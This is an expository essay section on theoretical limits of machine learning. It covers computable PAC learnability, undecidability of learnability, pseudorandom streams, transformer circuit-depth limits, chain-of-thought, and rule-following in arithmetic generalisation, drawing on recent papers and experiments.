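In mathematics, abstaining to avoid errors does mean missing some correct answers. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a program can answer if it must never be wrong. If the program must also always reply "yes", "no" or "abstain", it has to abstain on some sentences that PA settles. Otherwise it would say yes to every theorem of PA and no to every sentence that PA refutes. That would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible by the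 earlier argument about "program e outputs 0". A program that doesn't have to reply can instead search for a proof or a refutation, but it will run forever on every sentence that PA leaves open.

Some narrower subjects, such as arithmetic with addition alone, do not have this problem. Imamura also stresses that the theorem is about the worst case and does not estimate how often real systems are wrong.

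### Learning from random samples

Valiant's PAC model replaces Gold's adversary with a single random source of examples. Suppose each example is a whole number with a label, 0 or 1. The learner knows a class of rules for labelling numbers. With high probability, it must find a rule whose error rate is close to the lowest in the class. The number of examples it needs may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the source.

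A class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of numbers on which the rules in the class produce every possible combination of labels. For example, the class of rules that give 1 to every number up to some threshold and 0 to the rest has VC dimension 1. These rules can give any single number either label, but they cannot give 5 the label 0 and 8 the label 1.

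This theorem allows uncomputable learners. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues required the learner to be a program that always answers, and its rules to be programs too. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes one of their examples. Rule i gives the label 1 to the number 2i, and also to 2i + 1 if program i stops on input i. All other numbers get 0. If every example is 2i with the label 1, a learner that must choose a rule from this class has to choose rule i. The rule's label for 2i + 1 would then show whether program i stops, so no program can be such a learner. A program can learn the class if it may use rules outside it, because it can then choose from all the rules that give the label 1 to at most two numbers.

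Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that another class has no computable learner even with this freedom, and Sterkenburg proved it. In this class, rule s labels x as 1 if program x stops on input x within s steps, and as 0 otherwise. As s grows, labels change only from 0 to 1. For any two numbers, the class therefore cannot include both a rule that labels only the first number as 1 and a rule that labels only the second as 1. Its VC dimension is 1, so it is learnable in the ordinary sense.

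Suppose a computable learner needs m examples to reach some modest accuracy on this class. Take any 2m numbers. A sample of m examples contains at most half of them, so the learner often does badly on some labelling of all 2m, and a program can find such a labelling by trying the learner on every possible sample. No rule in the class produces these labels, because the learner would do well on them if one did. The recursion theorem gives 2m programs that can each compute the numbers of all 2m. Each program computes the labels for these numbers, stops if its own label is 1, and runs forever if it is 0. For large enough s, rule s produces these labels, which is a contradiction.

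Thus no computable learner can learn this class, although each rule in it is trivial to learn on its own. The proof assumes that the learner answers on every sample. If the labels always come from some rule in the class, a program can try s = 1, 2, 3 and so on until a rule fits. The program will run forever on a sample that no rule fits, which may happen if some labels are wrong. Partial predictors have a similar advantage over total ones in learning streams.

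Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, prove that a class has a computable learner exactly when its effective VC dimension is finite. If a class has VC dimension k, then for any k + 1 numbers there is some combination of labels that no rule in the class produces. They define the effective VC dimension as the smallest k for which a program can find such a combination for any k + 1 numbers. Sterkenburg's class has VC dimension 1 but infinite effective VC dimension. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, extend this kind of result to any finite number of labels.

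Delle Rose and colleagues also answered a question that Sterkenburg had left open. They built a class of rules that a program can learn using only rules from the class, but the number of examples such a program needs grows faster than any computable function. No program can therefore compute, in general, how many examples will be enough.

Another of their classes has no computable learner that works from random samples, although a learner that need not be computable can learn it one example at a time with a fixed limit on its mistakes. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) reports that a program can also learn any class of this kind with a fixed limit on its mistakes, provided that a program can list the class and the labels always fit some rule in it.

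These impossibility arguments do not rule out a computable learner for a neural network of fixed size. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16 billion) rules in a single pass, so a program could try every setting of the weights on the sample and keep the best one. The search would take far too long to be useful, but it would eventually finish, which is all that computability requires.

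### Deciding whether a class is learnable

*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that no program can determine, for every class of rules, whether the class is learnable. In a simplified version of the proof, we list all the rules that give the label 1 to only finitely many numbers. Given a program M, we put the kth rule in the class if M is still running after k steps. If M eventually stops, the class is finite and therefore learnable. If M never stops, the class contains every rule on the list, so its rules can produce any labels on any finite set of numbers, and the class is not learnable. A program that could always decide learnability would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

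Caro also constructs a class that is learnable if and only if a given set of axioms is consistent. If axioms such as those of PA are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the class is learnable, even though it is.

Sterkenburg shows that even when learners must be computable, there are infinitely many classes whose learnability the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute, provided those axioms prove no false sentences of arithmetic. Others had thought that requiring computable learners might avoid such unprovability. In 2019 Ben-David and colleagues had described a learning problem whose learnability the same axioms leave open, and attributed this to a definition that allowed uncomputable learners.

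Caro cites earlier proofs that deciding whether a computable class has finite VC dimension is as hard as any Σ2 question. So even with unlimited time to revise its guesses, no program can settle on the right answer for every class. *On statistical learning of graphs* (2025) finds the same level of difficulty for learning problems defined by computable graphs.

Caro concludes that we cannot fully automate the assessment of new learning models. Mathematicians can still prove that particular classes are learnable, and developers can measure how well a trained model does without settling whether a class is learnable. The model's error rate on 10,000 fresh examples from a source will usually be within one percentage point of its true error rate on that source.

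### Streams that defeat every efficient predictor

A larger model can learn a smaller one's diagonal stream, but there may be some computable streams that no model of practical size can learn. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. The generator is secure if no efficient program can distinguish its output from fair coin tosses by more than a negligible margin.

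A predictor that did well on the generator's output would break the generator, because we could tell that output from coin tosses by counting correct predictions. If the predictor were right about 55% of the bits, we would expect about 5,500 correct predictions in 10,000 bits. With coin tosses we would expect about 5,000, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 150. So if the generator is secure, every efficient predictor does almost no better than chance on the streams from nearly all seeds, once the seeds are long enough.

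A pseudorandom generator gives a version, for efficient learners, of a truth that every learner misses. Putnam constructs a different stream for each predictor, but here we fix the generator first, and no efficient predictor succeeds across its whole family of streams. A single stream would not be enough, because a predictor can have its seed built in.

If the seed has 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possible streams. A predictor with unlimited time can take a majority vote among those that still fit the data, and it will make at most 128 mistakes. A few hundred bits of the stream are usually enough to identify the seed, but an efficient program cannot compute the seed from them.

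All this depends on the unproved assumption that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. The existence of one-way functions would imply P ≠ NP, which is also unproved. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that we do not yet know whether hard problems remain hard on typical inputs, or whether they support secure cryptography. Many other negative results about efficient learning are also conditional. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys results for the PAC model that assume various computational problems are hard.

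If the assumption is false, something close to a universal efficient predictor exists. Suppose an efficient process uses random bits to produce some data. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as the ability to sample, with almost the right probabilities, random bits that could have produced the data. A predictor could then rerun the process with those bits to predict what comes next. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that universal extrapolation is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. The definition requires success only at infinitely many data lengths, so the predictor might fail at others.

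*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) connects this to Solomonoff's idea of predicting with short programs. It proves that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when, for a significant share of strings, it is hard to find the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a polynomial time limit.

Many pseudorandom number generators in everyday use are not secure, and trained models can learn them. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict such generators with moduli up to 2³². *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extends this to permuted congruential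 generators, which scramble each number before output and pass standard statistical tests with much smaller moduli than linear congruential generators need. The models could predict generators whose constants they had not seen in training.

The number of outputs these models needed to reach 90% accuracy was proportional to the square root of the modulus, so adding two bits to the modulus doubled the number needed. If this pattern continued to a modulus of 2¹²⁸, a model would need on the order of 10¹⁹ outputs.

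These theorems apply to encrypted messages, but they do not limit how well a model can learn a language, because ordinary text is not the output of a secure generator. Kalai and colleagues use decryption as their example of a question that takes too much computation to answer, and they count "I don't know" as a valid answer.

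## What trained networks can represent and what training finds

Trained networks also fail on tasks much easier than predicting a secure generator. A small transformer that usually adds 20-digit numbers correctly may get every sum of 21-digit numbers wrong. Such failures can happen because no setting of the network's weights gives the right answers, because a good setting exists but training does not find it, or because training finds a rule that works only on data like the training data. More computation overcomes some of these problems, while others require different data or different assumptions.

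### How much one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text combines information from its own and earlier positions in the layer below. Information can therefore pass through only a fixed number of steps before the network outputs the next token. A longer text adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but no layers.

Theorists compare this with a circuit of simple gates. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can simulate one pass of a transformer, however long the text is. If the transformer stores each number with a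 fixed number of bits, AND, OR and NOT gates are enough. Theorists more often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and then the circuit also needs majority gates.

This difference matters for parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity, and on long random strings they do barely better than guessing. Both limits have been proved unconditionally. With the extra precision, the transformer can average the bits accurately enough to count the ones, and the count determines the parity.

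Counting is not enough for tasks where order matters. Suppose each move in a game rearranges five cups, and the player must give the final arrangement. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with 60 possible moves and 60 possible final arrangements, so a random guess is right one time in 60. It proves that for any fixed number of layers, a network's accuracy in a single pass on random sequences of moves falls towards 1/60 as the sequences get longer.

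The proof assumes that constant-depth circuits with majority gates cannot solve the problem on every input. This is a slightly stronger form of the widely believed conjecture that such circuits are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹).

The assumption concerns only the hardest sequences, so the proof must extend it to typical ones. Let the moves be g₁, ..., gₙ. We choose random rearrangements h₀, ..., hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new sequence is completely random, whatever the original was. When we combine the new moves, all the hᵢ cancel except h₀ and hₙ, so we can recover the original answer from the new one.

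Suppose a circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random sequences. We could disguise any sequence in many ways and run the circuit on each version. Its errors might follow a pattern, but the pattern would be the same for every original sequence, so we could build that pattern into a larger circuit and have it find the answer that best fits the results. For this set of 60 moves, only one answer can fit well. The larger circuit would still have constant depth and would solve every sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

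The theorem is about what happens as sequences get longer, and adding layers lets a network handle longer ones. A circuit can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 moves. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 moves respectively. So the excluded problems are easy for a slightly deeper network, unlike the truths that every program misses.

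Ordinary text can contain similar problems, such as following a chess game in certain notations or working out what a program does (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026). *M²RNN* (2026) addresses such problems with a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. The updates must be complex enough, because some simpler recurrent networks have the same limitation as transformers.

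### Writing out the steps

A transformer can also take more steps by writing out its reasoning in a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. In the cup game, it can write down the arrangement after every move, so each pass only has to apply one move to the previous arrangement.

Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize how much chains of different lengths add to what a transformer can solve. If the chain grows only logarithmically with input length, the transformer can still solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can. With chains of polynomial length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With unlimited chains, transformers can simulate any program.

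The simulation uses the chain to record a Turing machine's work. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one square at a time. At each step, the transformer records the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol at the current square, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's position, looks back to the machine's last visit to that square, and reads the symbol written then. An external memory, such as a tape the network can write on, can do the same job more directly.

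A transformer with an unlimited chain of thought is like a partial predictor, because it may never answer. With any fixed limit on the chain, it is a total predictor. Raising the limit lets it solve the cup game, but there is still a diagonal stream that it fails to predict.

He and colleagues prove that the content of the chain matters as well as its length. If we replace a finished chain with filler, accuracy drops to what a fixed number of passes could achieve without the chain. They trained small transformers to write each arrangement in the cup game, and the transformers got every answer right on sequences of up to 128 moves. When filler replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

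Larger models also depend on their chains. In tests by He and colleagues, open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters were given the task in words. With a chain, the largest was right 62% of the time for four moves and 29% for eight, but no model exceeded 3% without one. On sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of several open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences made little difference, because a single pass can still find a sentence that states the answer. These drops show that the models relied on their chains, but not that the problems require a chain, since nobody knows how many of the problems a single pass could solve.

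### Solutions that training misses

One experiment used a different set of 60 rearrangements, for which stages of counting are enough to find the answer. Constant-depth circuits can therefore solve the task for sequences of every length. But networks without a chain solved only a quarter of sequences of 128 moves. They found the part of the answer that depends on how often each move occurs and guessed among the four remaining possibilities. He and colleagues attribute this to training. That is plausible, but the theorem guarantees a solution only for some fixed number of layers, which may be more than the four these networks had.

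Another of their results is better evidence that training failed. They trained networks to write down only some of the arrangements, so that each pass had to combine several moves. Accuracy stayed at chance unless the network wrote down every arrangement. They take this as evidence that the chain must grow with the input. But a chain that records every second arrangement also grows with the input. Each pass would have only 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 cases, which a network could store. Four-layer networks could follow about 30 moves without any chain, so the theorems do not explain why shorter chains failed.

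This problem does not arise in the computability theorems, because they allow an exhaustive search through the weight settings. Better training methods can sometimes find the solution much faster. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some tasks of this kind, training finds a method that also works on longer inputs.

### Training on random programs

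In an influential earlier paper, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks, one at a time, including arithmetic and reversing strings. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts such tasks by the kind of memory they need, from a fixed number of states to an unlimited tape. The team found that external memory helped.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on all 15 tasks at once. They trained others on the outputs of random programs, hoping to approximate Solomonoff's universal prior. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128. They compared transformers with several kinds of recurrent network, some with a stack or a tape, each in three sizes.

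They also used a random source for which the best possible Bayesian predictor is known. In this source, the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it. The large transformers matched the best predictor on sequences of 256 bits, their training length, but failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, where LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, did best. The source was the same at both lengths, so the transformers had learned a method that worked only at lengths like those in training.

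Larger networks generally did better, and transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, which they had not trained on. In theory, a trained network reproduces the program generator's probabilities if it can represent them and training finds the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Even perfect training would not produce a universal predictor, because the limits on the programs make those probabilities computable.

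### A preference for simple functions

Networks may be biased toward simple functions even before training. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, about networks that compute yes-or-no functions of several bits. Mingard's team repeatedly chose a network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed, which gives a prior over functions. A function's probability was roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K measures the length of the function's table of values after standard compression, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability. The result changed little when the team chose the random weights in a different way.

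If real data also follow simple rules, this could help explain why networks do well on new examples. Mingard and colleagues see a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff's theory, because the network's prior includes every function in principle but strongly favours simple ones. They treat their complexity measure as a stand-in for the shortest program's length, which is uncomputable.

Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to this interpretation. The network's prior matches one particular kind of compression, and he thinks it means little to call it an approximation of a universal prior. Every computable learner makes restrictive assumptions, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit a network's assumptions.

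The objection seems right. Standard compression methods rely on repeated patterns, so they cannot shorten the first million binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. Solomonoff's prior gives that string a far higher probability than a prior based on such a method would. Including every function is also a weak property when the number of inputs is fixed. There are 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven bits, and a learner whose prior gives them all the same probability learns nothing about inputs it has not seen, because such learning requires a prior that favors some functions over others.

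### Tasks that are rare in training

Training replaces this initial preference with one that depends on the data. Suppose each training sequence comes from one of many sources, chosen with fixed probabilities. The predictor with the lowest expected logarithmic loss is then the Bayesian mixture of the sources, with those probabilities as its prior. A network that has learned this mixture can infer the likely source from its input text without changing its weights.

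The loss bound for mixtures implies that an exact Bayesian loses at most 20 extra bits on a source with a prior probability of one in a million. Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a network that only approximates the mixture may do far worse. If its expected loss is within η bits of the minimum, its extra squared error on a source with prior probability w can be as large as a constant times η/w. Averaged over all sources, the extra error is at most a constant times η.

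Suppose that a source with probability one in a million always produces the same stream, and that its opening bits almost never come from any other source. A network could match the ideal mixture everywhere else but guess at random for the next 1,000 bits of this stream. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, and the guesses occur in about one training sequence in a million, so they raise the expected loss by only about 0.001 bits. Training therefore gives only a weak signal to correct them, but someone who uses the network on this source will see 1,000 random guesses.

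More data from the rare source would help. If 1% of the training sequences came from it, the same guesses would add about ten bits to the average loss, and training would be much more likely to remove them. Li and Teng therefore recommend adding examples of important but rare tasks.

A source missing from the training mix is more like a truth to which a prior gives probability 0. If no mixture of the other sources predicts it well, more data in the prompt will not solve the problem, although new training might. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports earlier experiments in which small transformers had to work out a linear or polynomial function from examples in the prompt. The transformers did well on functions like those in training and tolerated small changes, but failed badly on very different functions.

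### Addition and the problem of following a rule

Barman and colleagues connect these failures to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defined another operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both rules. The puzzle is what fact about their past use of "plus" makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 plus 57.

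The puzzle resembles Goodman's riddle about emeralds, but it concerns what a word means instead of what to expect. Barman and colleagues conclude that passing a finite test does not show that a model has learned the intended rule, even if the test includes unfamiliar cases.

To test this, they trained language models to add numbers up to a certain length and then gave them longer numbers to add. The table shows the percentage of sums that two of the models got exactly right.

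| Model and longest numbers in training | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Extra information about each number's value | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Labels that help line up the digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
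| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Extra information about each number's value | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The column labels greatly improve the model's results on longer numbers, although they do not specify how to add or carry. As with Gold's learners, the outcome depends on the assumptions the learner starts with.

Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit method for adding numbers one digit at a time. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five digits to 39% with 35. A steady error rate of 2% or 3% per digit would produce about the same figures, so the decline does not suggest that the model used a different rule for long numbers. But only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a fully correct record of the steps, so a right answer was weak evidence that the model had followed the method.

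In another test, models wrote a formula for a school word problem and then applied it to a similar problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote correct formulas for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the matching problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with much larger ones. The formulas were the same in both cases, so the extra errors came from the calculations, and a calculator could remove many of them.

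These experiments show real weaknesses, but Kripke's argument does not explain them. It also applies to a person or a pocket calculator that has never made a mistake. It applies to the tests of abstraction and repeated steps that Barman and colleagues recommend, because those tests are finite too. Checking the steps is still useful, since it can rule out many wrong methods that give the right final answers.

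They also make the fair point that learning in the limit does not answer Kripke, because it assumes that words keep the same meaning as the evidence grows. But they wrongly state that a set is computable in the limit exactly when one program can list its members and another can list everything else. That condition describes the computable sets. The halting problem is computable in the limit but does not meet it.

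### Why proofs of open problems do not conflict with the theorems

AI systems have recently proved several famous open problems in mathematics. This does not conflict with the impossibility theorems, because a program that checks every possible string in turn will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one.

This search is hopeless in practice because there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 letters. Finding a proof in days is therefore a great achievement, even though the task was always computable. The theorems rule out more general abilities, such as deciding for every sentence of arithmetic whether it has a proof.
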